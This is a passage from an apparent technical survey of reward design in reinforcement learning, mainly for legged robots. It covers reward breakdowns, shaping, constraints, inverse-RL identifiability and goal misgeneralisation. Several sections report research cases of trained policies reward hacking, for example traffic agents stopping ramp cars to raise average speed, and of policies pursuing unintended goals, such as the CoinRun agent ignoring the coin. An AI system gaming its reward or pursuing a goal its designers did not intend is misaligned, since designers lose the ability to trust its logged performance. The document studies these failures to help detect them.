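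A useful module that reaches its maximum early can get too little weight. Suppose that four modules have a correlation credit of 0.9, a survival module has 0, and the language model rates all five equally (invented numbers). The formula and settings that Liu, Wang and colleagues report would give the survival module a weight of 0.10 and each of the others 0.22. The prompts add to this bias by repeating Eureka's rule about flat terms and recommending modules whose values "changed a lot during training".

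MLREF still did well overall. On 17 tasks, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model, Liu, Wang and colleagues compared it with Eureka and RF-Agent, a recent system that searches a tree of complete reward functions. MLREF's average score was 25.2% higher than the better of the two on seven tasks that the paper groups as locomotion, and 6.6% higher on ten manipulation tasks. It had the best result on four of the locomotion tasks but only two of the manipulation tasks.

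The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time and tested the results on three tasks. Here are the scores as a percentage of the full system's:

| Version | Ant | Bottle cap | Block stacking | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No permanent collection | 92% | 100% | 27% | 73.2% |
| No correlation credit | 94% | 84% | 14% | 63.9% |
| No reflection | 77% | 65% | 18% | 53.3% |

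Most of the loss in each average comes from block stacking, where even the full system succeeded only 31% of the time, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points over five training runs. When that task is excluded, removing the correlation credit lowers the average by about 11%.

None of these versions isolates the value of per-term feedback. The version without reflection skips the written analysis but still gives the language model the raw training statistics. In the version without correlation credit, the language model sets the weights and still has access to the same numbers. Eureka's 2023 ablation therefore remains the more direct evidence that the per-term numbers themselves help.

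## When a term's value misstates the behaviour it stands for

A reward term may not track the behaviour it is named after, although engineers and language models that edit a reward after reading a breakdown usually assume it does. A policy can raise a term while doing the task worse, a shaping term can fall as the robot improves, and a term can rise only as a side effect of the policy learning something else. If a behaviour has no term, the breakdown looks the same whether that behaviour gets better or worse.

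### Terms that rise while the behaviour gets worse

*Reward hacking* means obtaining high reward through behaviour the designer did not intend. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied it in four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote a *true reward* for what the designer wants and nine *proxy rewards* that are each slightly wrong, then trained policies on the proxies and scored them on both kinds of reward.

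In one traffic task, the true reward depends on the average commute time, but the proxy uses the average speed of all the cars. Policies with small neural networks let cars merge from a ramp onto the highway. Policies with larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp so that highway traffic didn't have to slow down for them. As an invented example, suppose that 18 cars are on the highway and two are on the ramp. If everyone merges and drives at 20 m/s, the average speed is 20 m/s. If the two cars on the ramp stop and the others drive at 25 m/s, the average rises to 22.5 m/s, even though the stopped cars never finish their commutes.

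Larger networks led to lower true reward for five of the nine proxies. For four of those, the true reward dropped sharply at a particular network size, a change Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. The drop was hard to predict from the results of smaller networks.

A term can correlate with the intended behaviour even when the policy is reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 episodes and found that it was usually positive, even where reward hacking occurred. It was also lower for trained policies than for policies from early in training. A term that correlates with the intended behaviour early in training may therefore stop being a good measure of it once the policy has optimised that term.

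Recent papers on walking robots report similar problems. The reward in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) includes a term for swinging the feet. Without it, the policy could stay in one place and collect the maximum reward for smoothness, for not slipping and for keeping its feet on their targets. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), policies trained from scratch on stepping stones and balance beams tended to halt in front of obstacles to avoid falling. The designers added a bonus for moving at roughly the commanded speed, so the robot could slow down to climb without losing the bonus. A more common remedy is to reward reaching a position, but this robot cannot measure how far it has travelled.

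A policy can also exploit the flat top of a tracking score. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid that crept forward whenever the command was to stand still. Its tracking term was $\exp(-v^2/\sigma^2)$ with $\sigma = 0.5$ m/s, which still pays 0.85 at a drift of 0.2 m/s. Suppose that drifting makes balance easier and so earns a little extra reward, $g$ per m/s. For small speeds the tracking term loses only about $v^2/\sigma^2$, so the best speed is not zero but roughly

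$$v^* \approx \frac{g\,\sigma^2}{2}.$$

If $g$ is 1 (an invented value), the robot does best by drifting at about 0.13 m/s, and the logged tracking score is 0.93. Bora added a penalty proportional to the drift speed, active only when the command is zero. The slope of this penalty is the same at every drift speed, so standing still is best, at least locally, if the penalty's weight exceeds $g$. The measured drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s. The fix adds one more reward term and a weight to tune.

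The clearest evidence that a locomotion reward is at fault comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares Eureka and similar systems. Two of its authors watched videos of simulated humanoids from HumanoidBench, a set of tasks with hand-written rewards. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the hand-written reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two raters are very few, and an unnatural gait may still complete the task. But the researchers also scripted one policy that hops facing backwards and another that rocks in place, and both earned comparable reward. Rocking in place is neither walking nor crawling, and because nobody trained that policy, the fault must lie in the reward.

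### Gates and held-out metrics

A *gate* counts a reward term only when another condition holds. Bora's humanoid was supposed to lift one leg, and during training its foot height reached 61% to 69% of the target. Without exploration noise, the policy didn't lift the foot. The noise had tipped the foot onto its toe, which raised the foot's centre of mass while the foot still carried about 360 newtons, roughly half the robot's weight. Bora then counted foot height only when the contact force was below 1 newton. *Affordance-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Pedipulation* (2026) uses a simpler gate that applies one of its walking rewards only when the commanded speed is above a threshold.

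Language-model training uses gates too. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Write*, trained models to revise their own writing, with an answer reward $R_a$ and a process reward $R_p$ for useful revisions. To prevent the model from earning reward for good-looking revisions that lead to a bad answer, they combine the two as

$$R = \begin{cases} \alpha R_a + (1-\alpha) R_p & \text{if } R_a > 0,\\ R_a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

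The answer reward $R_a$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to a reference answer, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the process reward and its gate scored 83.8 on a writing benchmark, compared with 82.2 when trained on the answer reward alone. This comparison doesn't show whether the gate itself helped.

The gate can also make losing score higher than tying. $R_p$ can be as low as −1, so an answer that ties with the reference but has poor revisions can earn as little as $1.5\alpha - 1$, which is below zero if $\alpha$ is less than 2/3. Making the gated reward non-negative would avoid this.

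A gated term also gives the policy no signal if the policy never meets the gate's condition, as probably happened with the kettle in Eureka. The share of steps with an open gate also belongs in the log, because the gated term's logged value depends on it.

The other remedy is a *held-out metric*, a diagnostic metric that the designer also doesn't use in decisions about the reward, such as which version to keep. It takes little computation but requires discipline, because someone who tries 50 rewards and keeps the one with the best held-out score has begun to optimise that score.

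A held-out metric can also be wrong. Bora tested the humanoid by starting many simulated robots together and pushing them all after the same delay. A sideways push of 0.5 m/s knocked over 88% of them, but a push of 2.0 m/s from the same side knocked over only 50%. The robots were walking in step, so every push of a given size arrived at the same point in the stride. Adding more robots would have reduced the noise in the result but not this bias. With randomly timed pushes from four directions, the fall rate while walking rose from 3% at 0.5 m/s to 47% at 2.0 m/s.

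### Behaviour that no term measures

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews the rewards in 19 papers on self-driving cars and develops eight checks for common mistakes, one of which is to look for missing attributes. If a reward counts progress towards the destination but not the passengers' experience, the car may learn to accelerate and brake violently, which improves the progress term without worsening any other term in the breakdown.

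Early versions of the quadruped robot in *Isaac Sim-to-Real* scraped their calves along the ground when walking backwards. The designers stopped this by adding penalties for thigh and calf contact.

Bora removed the penalty on turning the waist from a humanoid's rough-terrain reward, following a configuration for a different robot. The waist then stayed at its 45-degree limit on every step. If the rest of the reward favours turning the waist even slightly to one side, and no penalty opposes it, the joint turns until it hits the limit.

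The twisted waist was not apparent from the logged statistics. With the twist, reward was 27.4 and the fall rate was 2.8%. After Bora corrected it, reward was 25.7 and the fall rate was 5.3%. The rewards aren't strictly comparable, because the corrected version has an additional term. Controlling the waist may really have increased falls, but the difference comes from one simulated training run. Bora fixed the waist by giving it a target angle and rewarding the robot for following it. With a dozen or more joints, even a simple penalty on each one adds many more terms to balance.

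A missing term can matter more when the robot touches people. *A Bird's-Eye View* also tested simulated care robots, including one that scratches a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark's main reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. It scored poorly on a separate reward that represents the patient's preferences. Videos don't reliably reveal this problem, because force is hard to see. The raters' judgements of whether a robot had completed its task correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for robot-arm tasks, but only 0.36 for care tasks.

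One way to look for missing terms before training is to compute the returns of two episodes that differ only in the behaviour of interest. If the returns are equal, the reward doesn't measure that behaviour. To find terms with too little weight, Knox and colleagues similarly compared the returns of a car that stays parked and one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine rewards for which they could do this, seven gave the crash a higher return.

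They also calculated how much risk each reward tolerates. If success, failure and doing nothing have returns $G_s$, $G_f$ and $G_0$, attempting the task has the higher expected return whenever the chance of success exceeds

$$p = \frac{G_0 - G_f}{G_s - G_f}.$$

If a robot earns 10 for climbing a flight of stairs, −20 for falling and 0 for waiting at the bottom, then $p$, the success rate at which climbing and waiting have equal expected reward, is 2/3. The reward therefore favours climbing even if the robot falls nearly a third of the time. Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often drunk 16- and 17-year-olds crash, and none of the nine driving rewards required a car to be safer than those drivers.

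These checks need no training runs, but they only find problems that someone thinks to test for. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a more general measure of how well a reward's rankings agree with a person's preferences. According to the paper, the result may be unreliable if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

### Constraints in place of penalties

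Adding a penalty for a behaviour that the reward left out doesn't guarantee that the policy will avoid it. Suppose, with invented numbers, the care robot loses 0.001 reward for every newton above 50, and pressing with 3,000 newtons gains it an extra 4 in scratching reward. The penalty is only 2.95, so the robot will probably still press that hard.

A *constraint* sets a limit instead of a price. The algorithm maximises the return $J$ subject to a limit $d$ on some cost $C$, such as average contact force. One standard method multiplies the cost by a weight $\lambda$ and adjusts the weight during training:

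$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. The weight keeps growing while the policy exceeds the limit and shrinks when it is within it, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right price.

The designer still has to choose the limit. If no policy can do the task within it, $\lambda$ grows until the policy stops doing the task. A limit on an average also permits rare extremes. A robot that presses with 3,000 newtons on one step in 60 and doesn't touch the patient on the others averages 50 newtons, so a safety limit should apply to the peak force or to how often the force exceeds a threshold. Because $\lambda$ changes during training, the unweighted cost is the number to log.

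Legged-robot designers often use something between an ordinary penalty and a constraint. *GeCCo* (2025) trains a policy to place a robot's feet on chosen contact points. Because the main reward could encourage fast movements, the paper adds a penalty after a certain curriculum level for foot speeds above 1.75 m/s when walking and 0.5 m/s when manipulating objects. A large enough task reward could still outweigh this penalty. Kordos and colleagues' method, which discounts the reward that follows a violation, is closer to a constraint.

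### Shaping terms and their logged sums

Thirteen of the 19 driving papers included at least one shaping term, such as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane. Knox and colleagues studied eight of those papers in detail, and none of the eight explicitly separated the shaping terms from the true reward. In one, on a racing game, the researchers acknowledged that the car didn't take the best line through corners because the reward kept it in the middle of the track.

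*Potential-based shaping* avoids this problem in theory. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$ that is higher in more promising states, such as when the robot is upright, and the shaping term pays for changes in it:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

With no discounting, $\gamma$ is 1 and the intermediate potentials cancel over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} F_t = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

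A robot that loses and regains its balance gets nothing for the round trip. With $\gamma$ below 1, the discounted sum cancels in the same way:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The policy cannot control the starting potential. If the designer also sets the potential to zero in terminal states, shaping shifts the discounted return of every policy from a given start by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

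Most logs, however, add up rewards without discounting. Each payment is $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ minus $(1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s_{t+1})$, so the logged sum is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} F_t = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Phi(s_t).$$

When a potential-based shaping term, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, is summed without discounting, part of the total grows with the length of the episode. In an invented example, a robot's posture term uses a potential of 1 while the robot is upright and 0 after a fall, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Each upright step adds −0.01, so a robot that stays up for 1,000 steps logs −10. One that falls on step 100 logs −1.99, including −1 for the fall. The posture total is about five times as negative for the robot that never fell.

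If the potential is negative, such as minus the distance to a goal, the drift is positive instead. A robot standing still 10 metres from its goal logs +0.1 on every step, which looks like steady progress. In both cases it is easier to log the potential itself as a diagnostic metric and ignore the shaping entry, though this adds a line to the log.

Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tried potential-based shaping on a simulated running robot. They found that discounting inside the shaping term made training unstable, so they set $\gamma$ to 1 there and kept 0.99 in the learning algorithm. This removes the drift from the log but puts a small bias into the training signal. The discounted sum becomes

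$$\gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t),$$

so the algorithm also receives a direct reward of about 1% of the potential on each step. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that this technically sacrifices the guarantee.

One study trained three sets of ten policies: one without shaping, one with ordinary shaping terms for posture, height and joint angles, and one with the same terms as potentials. All three sets performed similarly, but without shaping the robots ran with their legs turned inwards. Ordinary shaping corrected this but slightly lowered the return from the original reward terms. Potential-based shaping also corrected it, with a slightly higher return and less than half the variance between runs, and was much less sensitive to the choice of weights.

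The ordinary shaping terms quickly reached their maximum, while the potential-based terms stayed centred on zero. These potential-based terms would average close to zero for any policy. The posture potential lies between 0 and 1, so over 1,000 steps its average change per step can't exceed 0.001. Jeon and colleagues nevertheless see the result as support for the theory that potential-based terms don't change what the policy optimises. Someone following Eureka's rule about flat terms would rescale or discard a potential-based term even when it was working as intended.

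Clipping negative total rewards to zero also breaks the guarantee, because a robot can then step away from its goal without penalty and be rewarded for stepping back. Knox and colleagues describe the same loophole in functions that reward only progress, where the agent moves in circles and never reaches the goal.

### Terms that rise together

A reward term can improve without having any effect on training, just as foot slip fell in Fu and colleagues' experiments without being rewarded.

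A short calculation shows where such improvements come from. Let $J_i$ be the expected unweighted return of term $i$ and $\nabla J_i$ its gradient, the direction in which changing the policy's parameters raises it fastest. A plain gradient update with step size $\eta$ changes term $i$ by approximately

$$\Delta J_i \approx \eta\Big[w_i \lVert \nabla J_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{j\neq i} w_j\, \nabla J_i \cdot \nabla J_j\Big].$$

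The first part is the effect of the term's own weight. The rest comes from the other terms and can be large even when $w_i$ is zero. In principle an engineer could compute the two parts separately, but this requires a gradient estimate for every term, these estimates are noisy, and PPO's updates follow the formula only loosely.

Removing a term and retraining shows its effect more directly. *Learning Natural and Robust Hexapod Locomotion over Complex Terrains via Motion Priors* (2025) trained a six-legged robot with and without a reward for natural-looking movement. Without that reward, the robot jittered and followed its commanded velocity badly, even though the velocity reward was still there. An engineer who saw only the full reward's breakdown might have credited the good tracking to the velocity reward alone.

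Removing one term at a time can miss terms that overlap. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs, so damage to the car counts twice. Removing either penalty might change little, because the other still discourages crashes. With 12 terms and ten training runs per version, testing the full reward and each single removal takes 130 runs. Testing the removal of every pair takes another 660.

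Most designers rely on trial and error instead. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience to design a reward for a small grid world. The agent has to avoid being hungry for as much of the time as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. Participants chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and could change these rewards after watching an agent learn.

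One participant gave the agent 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 for being fed but thirsty. The best policy under that reward is to drink forever. Rewarding drinking seems sensible because an agent that does the task well both drinks and eats. 53% of participants submitted rewards whose best policy fails at the task in at least some layouts. Most had judged how good each state was without considering how the rewards would add up over time.

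Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their reward to the algorithm or settings they had used. They counted a reward as overfitted if another reward the participant had tried did clearly better with any of three standard algorithms. The 68% figure probably overstates the problem, because the threshold for "clearly better" was equivalent to only four more well-fed steps in a 200-step episode, and each participant had tried about four rewards, which gave many chances to cross it.

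Their computational experiment is stronger evidence. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents ate. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07. For 107 rewards participants had written, the correlations between pairs of learning algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Each reward had ten training runs, so some of the disagreement is noise, and a grid world is much simpler than a robot. Still, a term that helped with one algorithm and discount factor may not help with another. Checking the final reward under one alternative setting doubles the number of training runs.

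## Why a breakdown does not identify the learned objective

If every reward term measures what it should and the log is accurate, the breakdown shows how much of each quantity the policy collects. An engineer can use it to rule out some objectives the policy might have, but many usually remain, and these can lead to very different behaviour once the robot leaves its training conditions.

### What per-term returns imply about the weights

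Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to learn a task from an expert whose reward is unknown. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and they called the expected discounted sum of each feature the policy's *feature expectations*. If the features are reward terms, the feature expectations are the unweighted per-term returns:

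$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,(r_{1,t},\dots,r_{m,t})\Big], \qquad \text{expected return} = w\cdot\mu(\pi).$$

A policy that is optimal for some weights must score at least as high as every alternative under those weights. Each alternative therefore gives one inequality that the weights have to satisfy. Here are three invented policies, the only ones a robot can achieve:

| Policy | Tracking | Energy |
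| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 10 | −6 |
| Moderate | 8 | −3 |
| Slow | 3 | −1 |

Suppose that training produced the moderate policy. Set the tracking weight to 1 and call the energy weight $w$. The moderate policy scores at least as high as the other two if

$$8 - 3w \ge 10 - 6w \quad\text{and}\quad 8 - 3w \ge 3 - w,$$

which means that $w$ lies between 2/3 and 5/2. Every weight in this range explains the choice equally well.

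More alternatives narrow the range. A fourth policy with returns of 9 and −4.2 would raise the lower limit to 0.83. But the engineer needs to know the returns of policies that training could have found but didn't. A reward with 12 terms also has 11 unknown weight ratios.

Sometimes no weights fit. If the moderate policy's energy return were −5, $w$ would have to be both at least 2 and at most 1.25. Neither of the other policies would dominate the moderate one alone, but a mixture of them would. Running the fast policy in five episodes out of seven and the slow one in the rest also gives an average tracking return of 8, with an average energy return of −4.57, which is better than −5.

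Abbeel and Ng used mixtures of policies to imitate the expert. Their algorithm finds weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy on those weights, and repeats until no weights give the expert a significant lead. Some mixture of the policies then nearly matches the expert's feature expectations, so it performs nearly as well as the expert under any weights of limited size, including the true ones. Abbeel and Ng point out that the algorithm may not recover the true weights, and it doesn't need to. Two policies with the same breakdown are equally good under every weighting of the listed terms, so the breakdown is useful for comparing performance but doesn't identify the objective.

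### How the bound on the weights can fail

The range from 2/3 to 5/2 is valid only if the moderate policy is the best of the three. Suppose the energy weight in training was 0.5. The fast policy would score 7 and the moderate one 6.5, so a learning algorithm that settled on the moderate policy would fall 7% short of the best score. An engineer who assumed the policy was optimal would wrongly conclude that the weight was at least 2/3.

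If the policy may fall short of the best by up to $\varepsilon$, the range widens to

$$\frac{2-\varepsilon}{3} \;\le\; w \;\le\; \frac{5+\varepsilon}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 2$ it runs from 0 to 3.5, so the breakdown no longer shows that energy matters to the policy at all.

The bound can also fail if the breakdown omits a term. Suppose the three policies also have returns of −4, −1 and −1 for hard foot impacts, which nobody logged. A policy that weights tracking and impacts equally and ignores energy would score the options at 6, 7 and 2 and pick the moderate one. Its energy weight is zero, well outside the range. Logging impacts would fix this example, but another unlogged quantity that varies with energy could cause the same error. The objective also might not be a weighted sum. A policy that keeps its speed error below a threshold and otherwise saves energy has no fixed exchange rate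 between the two.

### Many rewards for one policy

Observing what the policy does in every state provides far more information than a breakdown, but even that doesn't determine the reward. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and this set always includes useless ones.

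Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give two extreme examples of rewards that make an observed policy optimal. If every action in every state earns the same reward, all policies are optimal. If an action earns 1 when it matches what the observed policy does and 0 otherwise, that policy is optimal by construction. To choose among possible rewards, Ng and Russell picked the one that separates the observed policy most clearly from the alternatives. This is sensible, but it adds an assumption that the behaviour itself doesn't support.

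Policies that act partly at random reveal more, because the probabilities of the actions show how strongly the policy prefers one to another. Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much. They assumed that the agent maximises its discounted reward plus a bonus for randomness, whose size is $\lambda$. A policy $\pi$ is then optimal for every reward of the form

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

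where $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, and $v$ assigns any number at all to each state. With 1,000 states and five actions, the reward has 5,000 unknown values. The policy provides 4,000 independent facts, because the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and so 1,000 values remain free.

The ambiguity arises because an action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for the rewards it leads to later. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and a robot at a junction goes left 88% of the time. Going left is then worth 2 more than going right. The robot might earn an extra 2 immediately, or an extra 2.22 one step later, which is also worth 2 at a discount factor of 0.9.

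### What other environments would add

Recomputing the same robot's best behaviour with a discount factor of 0.45 can separate the two explanations. The robot would still go left 88% of the time for an immediate reward, but only 73% of the time for the delayed one.

Cao and colleagues prove that observing an agent under two discount factors, or in two environments that respond differently to the same actions, determines the reward up to a constant if the differences are varied enough. For linear systems with quadratic costs, a standard model in control engineering, changing the discount factor is always sufficient. They also show that a known deadline can make a single environment sufficient, since the agent's choices change as time runs out. This doesn't help with a policy that can't observe how much time is left.

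Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. *Representational* ambiguity, which they regard as superficial, comes from changes such as doubling every reward, which never affect what the agent should do. *Experimental* ambiguity comes from rewards that agree in the situations someone has observed but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. They give an algorithm that removes experimental ambiguity by choosing which environments to observe. For a reward defined on $d$ states and a tolerance of $\epsilon$, the number of environments it needs grows only as $\log(d/\epsilon)$. Observing the agent in a few well-chosen environments can therefore provide more information about its reward than any number of extra episodes in the original environment.

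These results apply less directly to a trained robot than they seem to, because they assume that the agent finds the best behaviour afresh for each environment or discount factor. A frozen policy keeps responding as it learned to. An engineer could retrain it with a different discount factor, but that would produce a new policy, which might have learned a different objective. The reward used to train both policies is already in the code, so there is no need to infer it. A policy trained on many terrains and payloads comes closer to meeting the assumption, because it has learned a response to each.

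Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compared what different kinds of data leave undetermined, even in unlimited amounts:

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data can't reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Every optimal action in every state | any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Action probabilities of a policy that prefers better actions but sometimes takes worse ones | potential-based shaping, and redistribution among the outcomes of an action |
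| The exact return of every possible episode | shaping whose potential is zero at the start, and rewards for events the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of all possible fragments of behaviour | rewards for impossible events |

They also prove that anything computed from an ambiguous source is at least as ambiguous as the source. A breakdown is an average computed from the policy's behaviour, so it can't determine the reward any better than the policy does. The ambiguity is harmless if the engineer only wants a reward that produces the same optimal behaviour in the same environment, since all the candidate rewards do that.

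Not knowing which reward a policy optimises matters when the environment changes. Suppose a robot is deciding whether to step on a wet plank, where its foot slips half the time. One reward gives −2 for a slip and +2 for a firm step. Another gives +10 for a slip and −10 for a firm step. Both average zero, so a robot that has encountered only wet planks would behave the same under either reward. If the plank dries and the foot slips only 10% of the time, the first reward averages +1.6 and the second −8. These numbers are invented, but Skalse and colleagues prove the general result that wherever the dynamics change, a reward inferred from the old behaviour can have any expected value. They mention the move from simulation to the real world as one application. The proof requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself, as many locomotion terms do, such as penalties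 for hard landings.

### The coin at the end of the level

The theorems show what data can't rule out, and experiments with trained policies show that reinforcement learning does sometimes produce an unintended objective. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles on its way to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. They trained the agents with PPO on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end.

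When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*: the policy keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. The reward was correct, so this is not reward hacking. During training, an agent that had learned to reach the coin and one that had learned to go right would have had identical breakdowns, even if the log had also included distance travelled.

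An average score can hide the failure in the new levels too. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained with the coin always on the right picked it up in 59.13% of levels with the coin elsewhere, but a script that only moved and jumped to the right picked it up in 55.50%. The trained agent may have gained the extra 3.63 percentage points just by avoiding monsters and lava.

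In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten random seeds. Making the coin invisible barely changed their agent's reward. Langosco and colleagues' agent did slightly better than a policy that ignores the coin, so the coin may have had a small effect on that agent.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. Yet those levels would barely lower the logged reward of an agent that ignores the coin. If it still hits the coin in 55.5% of them, it misses the coin in about 0.9% of all levels, and its average coin reward falls from 10 to about 9.91.

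The experiment is also relevant to component value functions, which come from the critic. Langosco and colleagues found that their critic predicted high reward near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. They then made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times that it got there, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. The policy had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to value the wall. An engineer who studied only the critic's predictions would have misjudged the policy's objective, no matter how carefully the predictions were split by reward term.

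### Other objectives that fit the training data

Shah and colleagues give an example of the same problem involving weights. An assistant uses two of Alice's choices to learn how she books flights. First, she pays 7 for a non-stop night flight instead of 4 for a one-stop night flight or 8 for a one-stop day flight. Later, she pays 8 for a non-stop night flight instead of 5 for a one-stop night flight or 7 for a one-stop day flight.

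| | Cost | Each stop | Night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice's weights | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| Assistant's weights | +1 | −5 | +2 |

Both sets of weights lead to the same bookings, with a total cost of 15, no stops and two night flights. Avoiding stops settled both choices, so the data doesn't even determine whether cost is good or bad. The two sets would lead to different bookings in an invented choice between two non-stop flights, one by day for 4 and one by night for 8. Alice's weights score the day flight −4 and the night flight −11, so she would take the day flight, while the assistant's weights score them 4 and 10, so it would book the night flight.

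Training and use can differ simply in episode length. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent received a reward of 1 for each apple it collected and lost 1 each time a monster caught it. Shields destroyed monsters but earned no reward. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around, so shields were valuable. In 200-step tests, these agents often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on long episodes. Their behaviour was between pursuing the intended goal and always preferring shields. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Legged robots face a similar change because they often train on episodes of about 20 seconds and then walk for hours.

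Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in an agent that collected keys to open chests. It earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

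Sometimes the reward doesn't define which behaviour is correct. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. During training the target had always been both yellow and a line, so the reward did not favour colour over shape.

These experiments show that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but not how often it does. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it. Legged-robot training usually varies the terrain, payload and friction, which should rule out some unintended goals. But it can't rule out goals that depend on something that stayed constant, and designers may not notice what that was.

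### Whether policies pursue reward

The experiments so far assume that a policy has some goal in the world, such as a coin or the end of a level. It might instead pursue the reward itself. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that many people wrongly assumed policies do this. He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. For example, an agent rewarded for eating pizza would be a reward optimiser if it preferred to get the reward and go without the pizza.

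His argument starts from what reward does during training. In a simple version of the algorithms he discusses, each update changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $A_t$ is the advantage. The reward affects the policy only through $A_t$. The policy network itself receives observations and produces actions, and usually never receives the reward. An engineer can delete the reward function after training and the robot will walk exactly as before. Turner concludes that reward shapes the computations inside the network, and that nothing in this process guarantees that the network will come to value reward.

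One of Shah and colleagues' experiments supports the claim that an agent trained with reward needn't pursue reward. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow a bot that did so. The researchers then replaced this bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following and did far worse than a random policy. It could observe its own past rewards, and an agent that reliably pursued reward would have used that information to stop following. This is not a direct test of Turner's definition, because the agent never had to choose between reward and the task.

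*When is reward ever the optimization target* is a question posted in response to the essay. It summarises an objection from the pseudonymous writer gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner added a note in 2023 that his essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO, which adjust the policy directly and don't plan with a model of the world. The objection is strongest for systems that plan. If a program predicts the reward of several possible plans and carries out the best, changing its reward function changes its next decision. The question also asks for proofs or experiments that would show which algorithms optimise for reward and which don't.

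Some controllers are harder to classify. *AMOR*, a 2025 character controller, takes the weights of its reward terms as an input and changes its behaviour as soon as someone changes them. It doesn't calculate a reward before acting, but it has learned how behaviour should vary with the weights. Its behaviour is therefore easier to predict when the designer's priorities change, though only within the range of weights and situations it was trained on.

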